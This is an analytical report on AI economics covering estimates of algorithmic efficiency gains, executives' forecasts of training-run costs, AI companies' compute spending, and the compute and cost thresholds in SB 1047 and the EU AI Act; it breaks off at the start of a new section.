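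That value of k comes from only twelve Llama models, and the result is very sensitive to it. With the same yearly rise in b, a k of 0.20 (the value for Llama 2) gives 4.4 times a year, and a k of 0.12 (Llama 3.1) gives 12 times. The paper's full range is 1 to 50. Estimating k from all models at once lowers the rate to 2.7 or 3.5 times, depending on which models set the trend. These rates are probably too low, because developers with more compute have also tended to have newer methods, and some of the methods' effect is therefore attributed to compute.

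### The cheapest model at each score

Aaron Scher reached the highest of the usual estimates in December 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His method does not require modelling how compute affects ability. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks, made by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each score, such as 20 or 25, he found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed for that score falls.

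The median fall across his twelve lines is 16 times a year. An average weighted by how reliable he judged each line to be is 57 times, which he rounds to 60. The median is much more robust. The line for a score of 45 implies a fall of 30,000 times a year, and without it the weighted average drops from 57 to 25.

That line covers only seven months of 2025 and starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. Anthropic already had this more efficient model almost ready when xAI released Grok 3, so the drop in compute does not reflect a week of discoveries, as Scher recognises. Taking other research into account, Scher's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

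### Why the estimates disagree

A good part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on a single exam, MMLU-Pro. Their data can produce almost the whole range:

- Improvements shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period. That is about 3.5 times a year.
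- The smallest model from a major developer to score 15 per cent, after a correction for guessing, needed 50 times less compute by the end. Spread over the 26 months from January 2023, that is 6 times a year.
- With small developers included, the same requirement fell 8,000-fold, or about 63 times a year.

The first rate describes the average developer, while the last describes catch-up, meaning how fast the lowest cost of matching an earlier score falls. The catch-up rate matters more to a newcomer who wants a known ability as cheaply as possible, but it is based on the most extreme model at each date, and an error in a compute estimate can easily make a model look extreme.

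Some of those extreme models learned from larger ones. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's compute makes this look like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft got 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Much of Microsoft's figure probably comes from its Phi models, which rely heavily on machine-written training text.

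Scher argues that distilled models belong in a catch-up estimate, because later developers will have teachers to learn from. This is reasonable as long as someone has already paid for a teacher and lets others use it. Distillation can't be the whole explanation for the high rates, though. When Ho and colleagues put distilled models back into the Rosetta Stone data, their estimate went from 6 to 5 times a year. (They may have missed some in the first place, since developers often don't disclose distillation.)

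Reasoning models cause a different problem, because they need less training compute partly by using more compute on each answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10^23, which means training compute fell at a rate of 47 times a year. But the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, seven times as many as the older one. Scher estimates that running the tests cost $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

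Prices for running models, which do include those extra tokens, have fallen more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, it attributed a fall of about a factor of 3 a year to better methods. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

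Missing data probably makes catch-up look faster than it was. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish their training compute, so many of their models aren't in the data. If one of those models was the first to reach a score and used little compute, the trend line for that score starts too late and at too high a level of compute. Developers also train models for popular benchmarks, which they couldn't do for older models built before those benchmarks existed. Epoch AI thinks correcting for this would lower the estimates only slightly, because the newer models do better at other tasks too.

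In February 2026 Anson Ho, lead author on both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone, wrote for Epoch AI that he would not trust any particular number. His best guess was 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He also gave a reason to doubt that guess, which is that it would make DeepSeek-V3's methods a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are fairly similar.

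One of his checks is simpler than any of the statistical models. It compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but scores much higher on MMLU. Based on how much extra compute had raised the scores of other GPT models, this gap implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

### Gains that depend on scale

Even the low estimates may overstate how much researchers' inventions contributed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the improvements behind the 2024 result, which implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying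 the separate figures gave 21.7 times, while all the changes together gave only 7.9 times.

The big gains came from two changes that matter more as models grow. Until 2017 most language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token after another. Transformers, the design behind GPT and nearly every later model, process all the tokens in parallel. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model of 2023, gives an advantage of 352 times. The move to smaller models and more text, which MosaicML used to undercut GPT-3, contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale. All the other changes counted contribute a combined factor of 2.6.

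Together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. A developer who had trained with only 10^16 FLOP throughout would have gained about 20-fold in eleven years, or 1.3 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers much more than small ones.

The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a fiftieth of GPT-2's. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the scale to which their results are extrapolated, and that the dependence on scale might change over that range.

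The paper also includes no experiments on training data, and it assumes a constant twofold benefit from mixture-of-experts models, based on earlier work. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later estimates of 7 and 20 times, with the benefit growing with scale in both. Using these estimates would raise the total but strengthen the argument that the gains depend on large runs.

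Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), goes further and calls the 8-month halving time mostly an artefact of the method. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only built larger ones, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM would have kept growing, and the method would have recorded steady progress even though nobody had improved the algorithms. Byrnes guesses that better learning methods have added less than a factor of ten since the Transformer, or about 30 per cent a year.

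Byrnes also doubts Amodei's guess of 4 times a year, which would compound to 16,000 times over seven years. He suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation may drop from 60 to 40 per cent until engineers restore it. Counting that recovery as algorithmic progress would count the new chips twice. But Amodei gave 4 times as the current rate and thought progress had sped up, which weakens the objection to 16,000. Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models.

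He attributes a large part of the saving to better data, which the tests on old text barely measure. He splits the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into factors of roughly 6 for hardware, 5 for learning methods, 2.5 for software tuned to the chips and 8 for data. These are guesses, but the last three multiply to 100, close to the 94-fold fall that remains after accounting for the chips' rental prices. None of that remaining fall, which works out to 1.9 times a year, comes from replacing the LSTM, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and little comes from scale, because the rebuilds are small.

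### Checking the rate with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3

Two well-known models provide a check that needs no index. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and came out in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, took 3.3 × 10^24 and came out 21 months later:

(2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 3.3 × 10^24)^(12 ÷ 21) ≈ 2.9 times a year

This rate is a minimum if release dates are the right dates to compare, because V3 was more capable than GPT-4. If V3 was about as capable as GPT-4o, the rate rises to 5.1 times a year. GPT-4o scores 0.17 higher than GPT-4 on the Rosetta Stone scale, which corresponds to another factor of 2.75 in compute at a k of 0.168.

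However, using release dates overstates the rate. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent months preparing it for release, while DeepSeek released V3 soon after training. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training makes the gap 28 months instead of 21, which lowers the two results to 2.2 and 3.4 times a year. One pair of models isn't conclusive, but this pair fits a rate of 3 to 5 times a year much better than a rate of 60.

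Scher's own data suggest the same. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on his index, and the line for a score of 20, which starts with GPT-4, falls by a factor of 8.6 a year.

### From compute to dollars

Cheaper chips add to the saving. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies gains from hardware, methods and investment into a single growth rate, but only hardware and methods affect the cost of a fixed ability. If better methods cut that cost by a factor of 3 a year, and chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49 times a year, as it has so far, the cost falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year, or 78 per cent.

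The table applies the combined rates to a final training run that costs $40 million, the amortised estimate for GPT-4:

| Estimate | Less compute each year | Combined with chips | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling experiments | 2.1 times | 3.1 times | $1.3 million |
| Predicting old text | 3 times | 4.5 times | $450,000 |
| Many benchmarks on one scale | 6 times | 8.9 times | $56,000 |
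| Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | 8.6 times | 12.8 times | $19,000 |
| Ho's best guess | 10 times | 14.9 times | $12,000 |
| Cheapest models, median | 16 times | 23.8 times | $3,000 |
| Cheapest models, weighted mean | 60 times | 89.4 times | $56 |

The last row is not believable for GPT-4. It would mean that by March 2026 a developer could match the model with 10^20 FLOP, only about two and a half times what nanochat needs to match GPT-2. Rates that high can't last, though they may occur for a few months after an inefficient model sets a record.

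The combined rate may be too high. Some of the gain in chip performance comes from number formats with fewer bits, which help only after engineers have made training work in them. An estimate that also counts that engineering as algorithmic progress counts the gain twice. Renters may not get the hardware gain, since H100 rental prices rose in 2026. If rents stay flat and methods improve threefold a year, the $40 million becomes $1.5 million. GPT-2 is the only model with a long record of actual rebuilds, and the cost of rebuilding it has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year.

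Below a few hundred thousand dollars, the differences between the rows matter less, because salaries would cost more than the final run.

### Do small budgets catch up?

If everyone's compute goes further each year, small developers might eventually come close to the largest ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they will, because each further increase in compute improves a model's predictions by less. They assume that loss follows compute C as:

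loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

A "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every model, which buys 10^20 FLOP at the start. Each year, better methods make that money 2.8 times as effective, and better hardware makes it a further 1.4 times as effective. A frontier developer also starts with $1,000 and benefits equally from these improvements, but multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year.

With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the frontier developer is spending about $340 million on a model, while the meek one is still spending $1,000. The timing depends heavily on the exponent; with an older value of 0.057, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

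Later scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the assumption that both developers gain equally from better methods is wrong. The GPT-2 rebuilds, which are close in size to the meek budget, had a rate of 1.9 times a year. If the meek developer improves at that rate and the frontier developer at 2.8, the gap after ten years is 0.17, about twice as large as if both improved equally. Their losses still converge, but more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were scaling up, and that a lasting limit on compute would lead them to better methods for small runs.

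A small gap in loss may also correspond to a large gap in ability. Loss has a floor, so if two models keep improving, their losses must converge on it. The Rosetta Stone scale has no such limit, and capability on it rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. On this scale, spending that grows 3.57 times a year adds 0.21 to the frontier developer's lead every year. After five years, the lead is as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

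Small differences in accuracy also matter on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes 90 per cent of hundred-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 37 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues find that the large developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps. They are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning, machine-written data or direct competition between models.

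The record so far supports them only in part. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run, the best have moved closer to the best models overall, but they may have been expensive to train. The comparison by training budget had to rely on parameter counts alone, and the gap there seemed constant or growing. Mertens and colleagues, who include Thompson, attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute and expect developers without it to fall behind at the frontier.

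Any fixed level of ability eventually becomes affordable on a small budget. At the rates in *Meek Models*, a training run that cost $40 million in 2022 would cost $1,000 in about 2030. At the slower rate of the GPT-2 rebuilds, with the same gain from hardware, the cost would not fall to $1,000 until about 2033.

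## Executives' forecasts of billion-dollar training runs

While the cost of matching GPT-4 was falling, AI developers expected to spend far more on its successors. In September 2023, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the most expensive models then cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected several companies to have models costing around $1 billion in 2024, and models costing "several billion, perhaps even $10B" in 2025 (Amodei and Midha, 2023).

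Amodei returned to the subject at least twice in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* quotes him from a podcast by the manager of Norway's state oil fund. Later that year he gave a five-hour interview, which the Marketing AI Institute summarised.

| Date | Cost at the time | Forecast | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | about $100 million | $1 billion in 2024, several billion or perhaps $10 billion in 2025 | one model |
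| 2024, podcast | $100 million, with models in training "more like a billion" | $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or "maybe 2027" | one model |
| Late 2024, interview | about $1 billion | a few billion in 2025, more than $10 billion in 2026 | one training run |
| Late 2024, interview | not given | ambitions for $100 billion by 2027 | a cluster |

On the podcast, Amodei said "if we go to ten or a hundred billion", but the headline in Tom's Hardware gave only the higher amount, "$100 billion models". The Decoder instead reported that the cost would rise to as much as $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled predicting that progress would continue as the cost of a model rose to $100 million, $1 billion and then $10 billion, and added that "now we're getting to" such sums. It's unclear which of these three amounts he thought the industry had reached.

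He also didn't define the cost of a model in any of these remarks. His starting figure is reasonable if he meant rent for the final training run, since outside estimates for GPT-4's are $63 million to $78 million. It also fits the lower estimates of GPT-4's development cost. The two readings give very different results for later years.

### The most expensive runs since GPT-4

Growth from $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025 is tenfold a year. Even growth to $3 billion, a modest reading of "several", is 5.5 times a year. All the measured rates are lower. Cottier and colleagues found that amortised cost grew 2.4 times a year and expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. The title of Cottier and Rahman (2024), *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, implies 2.8 times a year. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5 times a year.

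The record since GPT-4 has risen more slowly still. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database at each date, and finds that the record grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. That is about twice a year. Starting from the amortised estimate of $40 million for GPT-4, the four rates lead to very different places:

| Growth each year | Most expensive run in July 2026 | Passes $1 billion |
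|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times (records in the database) | $400 million | late 2027 |
| 2.4 times | $740 million | late 2026 |
| 2.8 times | $1.3 billion | spring 2026 |
| 3.5 times | $2.6 billion | autumn 2025 |

Epoch AI's database and Epoch AI's growth rate differ by a factor of more than six. The higher rate is roughly what its other trends imply. Training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, so costs should grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year. But compute for the largest known runs has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 4.4 a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and 3 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, the largest run with an estimate. Dividing 3 by 1.49 gives the 2.0 in the first row.

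The largest runs may have grown more slowly since 2023, or the database may be missing some of them. Many of the newest leading models have no compute figure, and such omissions can only make growth look too slow. Poleg, who uses inflation-adjusted dollars, warns that the record may change as Epoch AI adds estimates. But a missing run would have to be enormous to make the 2023 forecast correct.

The record of about $400 million could well belong to Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 350 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. That would cost $400 million at the amortised price of $1.15 an hour, or $700 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, too late for Poleg's chart, would have taken 660 million H100-hours, which comes to $760 million at the amortised price and $1.3 billion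 at the rental price.

The first known run that plausibly cost a billion dollars in rent came in 2026, two years after Amodei expected several. By the amortised measure that Cottier and colleagues used for their forecast, Astra probably cost less than $1 billion, and less still if OpenAI trained it on newer chips that do more work per dollar. Their forecast of $1 billion by 2027 looks good. Grok 4 and Astra may both have cost more than these estimates if their developers spent much of the compute on reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently.

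The evidence for 2024 is better, at least for OpenAI. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released in the year to March 2025, including GPT-4.5, together cost about $500 million. Unless that estimate is badly off, no single run cost $1 billion. Anthropic wasn't at that level either, by Amodei's account. He later said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

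### Clusters cost what Amodei expected

The forecast about clusters has been much more accurate. Buying a cluster costs far more than any single training run on it, and the cluster used to train GPT-4 already cost around $800 million. In September 2024 xAI's Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would have cost $3.1 billion at $31,000 each.

Its successor, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That much hardware would cost $41 billion at the 2026 asking price for B300 servers, which is $68,035 per chip, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, according to Epoch AI, which would cost $101 billion at the same price. Meta surely pays less than the asking price and may install better chips, but these estimates also leave out the building and its power supply. A $100 billion cluster no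 longer looks like an exaggeration, though Amodei's forecast was easy to meet because he had spoken only of an ambition to build such clusters by 2027.

The "$100 billion" figure is perhaps a hundred times the cost of one training run. If a company used all of Colossus 2 for 90 days, the run would account for only a small part of the $41 billion, because the company would still have the chips afterwards.

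### What the companies spend

Company accounts are stronger evidence than remarks in interviews. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and a misstatement in it can lead to lawsuits. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $18.8 billion in the first nine months of the year.

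| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion (calculated) |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion (calculated) |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion |

The figure for late 2025 comes from a ratio that Anthropic calls "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by the cost of compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a ratio of 0.69 for that quarter. Compute cost about $7.4 billion in all of 2025. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $6.8 billion, based on press reports, was only 8 per cent too low.

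Unlike Sacra's totals, those press reports separate research and development from running models for customers. Of the $6.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute, $4.1 billion, or about 60 per cent, went to research and development and $2.7 billion to running models for customers. The company was much smaller that year. In 2025 the research and development share was 79 per cent at MiniMax and 95 per cent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had few paying customers. The $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026 also covers both kinds of work.

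Higher prices also account for part of the increase. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under Anthropic's multi-year deals. Sacra puts short-term compute spending at $5 billion, half the quarter's bill. Anthropic's chip-hours therefore grew less than its spending.

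Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would spend nearly $40 billion a year, about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. The hundredfold increase Amodei forecast has almost happened, but a year late and in Anthropic's total compute spending rather than the cost of a single training run.

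OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. Its longer-term projections are larger and less certain. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes two: a target of around $600 billion by 2030, given to investors in February, and a total of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, from a July presentation. The July figure also covers infrastructure, so the two may not include the same spending. Both cover every use of compute over several years.

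If Anthropic still spends 60 per cent of its compute budget on research and development, OpenAI spends half, and each puts 9.6 per cent of that into final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, Anthropic would spend $2.3 billion a year on final runs and OpenAI $2.4 billion. That is enough for one or two billion-dollar runs each. A run of more than $10 billion, the forecast for 2026, would take a fifth of OpenAI's committed compute spending for that year.

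A $10 billion run might come later. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and the rest of its projected $856 billion evenly over the next four years, it will spend about $200 billion a year, of which $9.7 billion would go to final runs at the 2024 shares. This estimate combines the company's own projection with ratios from 2024, so it shows little more than that $10 billion runs are conceivable before 2030.

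### Most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments

To calculate the 9.6 per cent share, Epoch AI took OpenAI's total compute spending for 2024 from press reports, separated out research and development, and estimated what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final training runs of the released models. The remaining $4.5 billion or so of research and development spending went on other work, including experiments such as training small versions of a model to test a new idea, machine-written training data, basic research and whole models that OpenAI never released.

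"Experiments" therefore includes all research spending not attributed to the final runs. If OpenAI trained a very large model in 2024 and abandoned it, the cost of that run is counted here, even if it hardly resembled an experiment. Errors in the other two numbers also affect this figure. Only large errors would reverse the finding, since the final runs would need to have cost five times the estimate to make up half of the research spending.

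Timing is a subtler problem. Denain and Wu compare a year's spending with the models released in the 12 months starting a quarter later, to allow for the delay before release. That window may well suit final runs, but research often contributes to later models. Some of OpenAI's 2024 research must have gone into GPT-5, which came out after the window closed. Some of the work behind GPT-4.5 dates from 2023, when the company was spending less. This method will therefore always make a growing company look more wasteful than a stable one. If the relevant research had cost half as much as the research done in 2024, the final runs' share would be 18 per cent instead of 10.

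The figures for smaller companies are uncertain because they rest partly on estimates. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed what they spent on research compute, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training and a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour. For one MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, their estimate ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Even without the Hailuo models, the 90 per cent interval for MiniMax's share is 6.4 to 23.5 per cent.

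Still, all three companies spent much more on finding out what to train than on training it, which makes the cost of a single model hard to define. A company can say fairly exactly what it paid for a final run, but not what the model cost to develop, because the same experiments serve several models and there is no correct way to divide their cost. If OpenAI allocated research spending to each released model in proportion to its final run, every model would cost about ten times its final run, so a model with a $100 million run would cost about $1 billion. If it counted only work that it would not otherwise have done, the same model might cost little more than $100 million.

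Whether to include failed experiments in a model's cost depends on what the figure is for. Accountants face the same problem with any joint cost, such as the cost of a drug when most candidates fail. Someone comparing the compute used for two models needs only the final runs. An investor deciding whether OpenAI can make money needs the whole research bill, including failures, because OpenAI can't expect to keep its lead if it stops paying for them. A company following the leader pays for its own final run plus whatever research it can't copy.

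Amodei's forecasts look much better as forecasts of research budgets:

| Year | Amodei's figure | Largest known final run, at $2 per H100-hour | OpenAI's research and development compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $1 billion | less than $0.5 billion (OpenAI, Epoch AI's rental estimate) | $5 billion |
| 2025 | several billion, perhaps $10 billion | $0.7 billion (Grok 4) | $9 billion |
| 2026 | more than $10 billion | $1.3 billion (GPT-6 Astra) | $25 billion (half of its commitment) |

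Anthropic's $4.1 billion for 2025 would also count as "several billion". But it would be too generous to say that Amodei was right about development cost, because he was talking about models from several companies, and these figures are whole budgets that each pay for many models. The Marketing AI Institute understood him to mean "per training run". Part of the growth from $100 million in 2023 to $9 billion in 2025 would also come from comparing the cost of one model with a company's whole budget.

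### Why an executive might aim high, or low

The obvious reason to forecast enormous costs is that it helps to raise money. One of the forecasts appeared on a venture capital firm's website and another on an investment fund's podcast. Midha recalled in the 2023 conversation that Amodei, when he was about to found Anthropic, said the company could get by with "like $500". Midha thought he meant $500,000, but he meant $500 million. Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million, far less than that, so the company had good reason to keep explaining why models would get more expensive.

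High forecasts also discourage rivals. A start-up with $50 million might try to compete if the best model costs $100 million and will soon be cheaper, but probably not if the next one will cost $1 billion. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (taekim) describes OpenAI using the size of its compute as a selling point to investors, for whom spending more than a competitor is a strength.

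Google and Amazon, which sell compute to Anthropic, also have a financial interest in the company and little reason to tell it that its plans are too big. Google is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers, with a hosting commitment of at least $121.3 billion, according to Sacra. Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

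But hype doesn't fully explain the missed forecasts, because Anthropic also gave investors a revenue projection that proved too low. In August 2025 it told them that 2026 revenue could reach $26 billion, according to Fortune, and it took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Amodei seems to have been roughly right about how much money would go into AI, even a little cautious about his own company, but wrong about how much of it would go into single training runs. One reason may be that developers found other good uses for compute, in experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

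Executives also have reasons to give low figures. Investors who worry about a bubble like to hear that a company is careful, and Anthropic has said that it trains and runs its models more efficiently than its rivals. Amodei complained in December 2025 that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and said two months later that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others. He gave his low figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet while arguing that DeepSeek's cheap model was nothing extraordinary, and a figure of several hundred million dollars would have undermined that argument. Amodei chose which model's cost to cite, though that doesn't make the figure false.

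In February 2026 he explained why he couldn't act on his most optimistic forecast. Data centres take one or two years to build or reserve, so Anthropic has to order compute before it knows what its revenue will be. If he bought $1 trillion of compute for a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (Fortune, 2026). The $1 trillion in his example would buy a year of compute for the whole company, not a training run.

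Anthropic's contracts are a better guide to its expectations than the trillion-dollar figure. By November 2026 it had agreed to purchases and leases worth $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. Only about half of that falls due before 2031. In the twelve months from the end of September 2026, $69.8 billion falls due, about three times the $21.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the previous twelve months. A single $10 billion training run would use about a seventh of that $69.8 billion. Tully calculates that the company can't cancel 70 per cent, by value, of the seven large contracts in its first filing.

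taekim argued that underestimating the demand for compute would cost Anthropic money, and the $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter suggests that it did. To avoid short-term prices, Anthropic has begun to buy chips for data centres that others operate, instead of renting all its compute. More of the cost of its training runs will then appear in its accounts as depreciation and less as rent, which may make a run of the same size look cheaper.

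## Training cost figures in laws and government reports

A twofold error in a training cost figure matters more in a law than in an executive's forecast, because it can decide whether a company has to comply. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. The bill covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP and the compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but later state laws have kept its compute threshold and dropped the cost threshold.

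### Whether 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million

On H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the compute threshold converts to:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million H100-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP of training costs $140 million, which is fairly close to the bill's $100 million threshold. The two would match at $1.42 an hour. The bill's findings give no source for the $100 million. Altman had said GPT-4 cost more than that, though it used only a fifth as much compute. Scaling up Stanford's rental estimate for GPT-4 gives about $370 million for 10^26 FLOP, so with 2022 chips the dollar threshold would not have excluded anyone who met the compute threshold.

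An earlier draft of SB 1047 had no cost threshold. According to the blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, it covered any model trained with 10^26 FLOP, or expected to be about as capable as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second condition would have kept covering models of that capability even as better methods reduced the compute needed to train them. Amendments replaced it with the $100 million threshold and required a model to meet both conditions. Supporters could then reassure start-ups, and the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* stresses that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million.

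The bill required developers to reasonably estimate the cost from average cloud rental prices when training began. This avoids confusion between rent, depreciation and purchase, but rents vary too much for a precise answer. In the spring of 2024, 70 million H100-hours cost $165 million at the middle of the range for one-year contracts and $335 million at SemiAnalysis's composite price. The estimate also depends on when training starts. On B200s, which do about 2.5 times as much work as H100s, the run would have cost $65 million at Ornn's prices in early March 2026 and $139 million six weeks later, so the bill would have covered a developer who started in mid-April but not one who started in early March.

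The bill also counted every operation equally, whatever the number format. At the 8-bit utilisation that Patel and Nishball reported for the end of 2024, an H100 cluster needs 36 million chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP. Those hours cost $71 million at $2 each and $97 million at the October 2026 price of $2.74. A developer who trained entirely in 8-bit could have exceeded the compute threshold while staying under the cost threshold.

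Developers would have had a reason to prefer the low estimates, because SB 1047 would have tied fines to the cost of a model's training compute. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, gives maximum fines of 10 per cent of that cost for a first offence and 30 per cent for later ones.

Two other numbers in SB 1047 match its compute thresholds less closely. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. That much compute costs $42 million at $2 an hour, so the cost condition would have excluded no one unless rents fell below 48 cents. The bill would also have required operators of clusters with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. Reaching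 that peak takes about 50,000 H100s, even in 8-bit arithmetic. But 32,500 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so a cloud company could have rented out enough chips to train a covered model without having to check the customer.

### The European Union's 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains. That much compute takes about 7 million H100-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 per hour and $19 million at $2.74. In late 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act, the same compute would have cost $21 million on a one-year contract and $46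 million at the composite price.

The EU AI Act does not give a cost for its training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An annex lists the estimated cost of training among the factors a regulator may consider, along with energy use, test results and the number of users. Scaling up the worked example in the European Commission's guidelines to 10^25 FLOP gives a rough estimate of 5.7 million H100-hours, or $11 million at $2 per hour.

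Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 3 per cent less compute than the European threshold, so whether the model reaches the threshold depends on how much compute DeepSeek used in post-training.

### From the cost of a run to the revenue of a company

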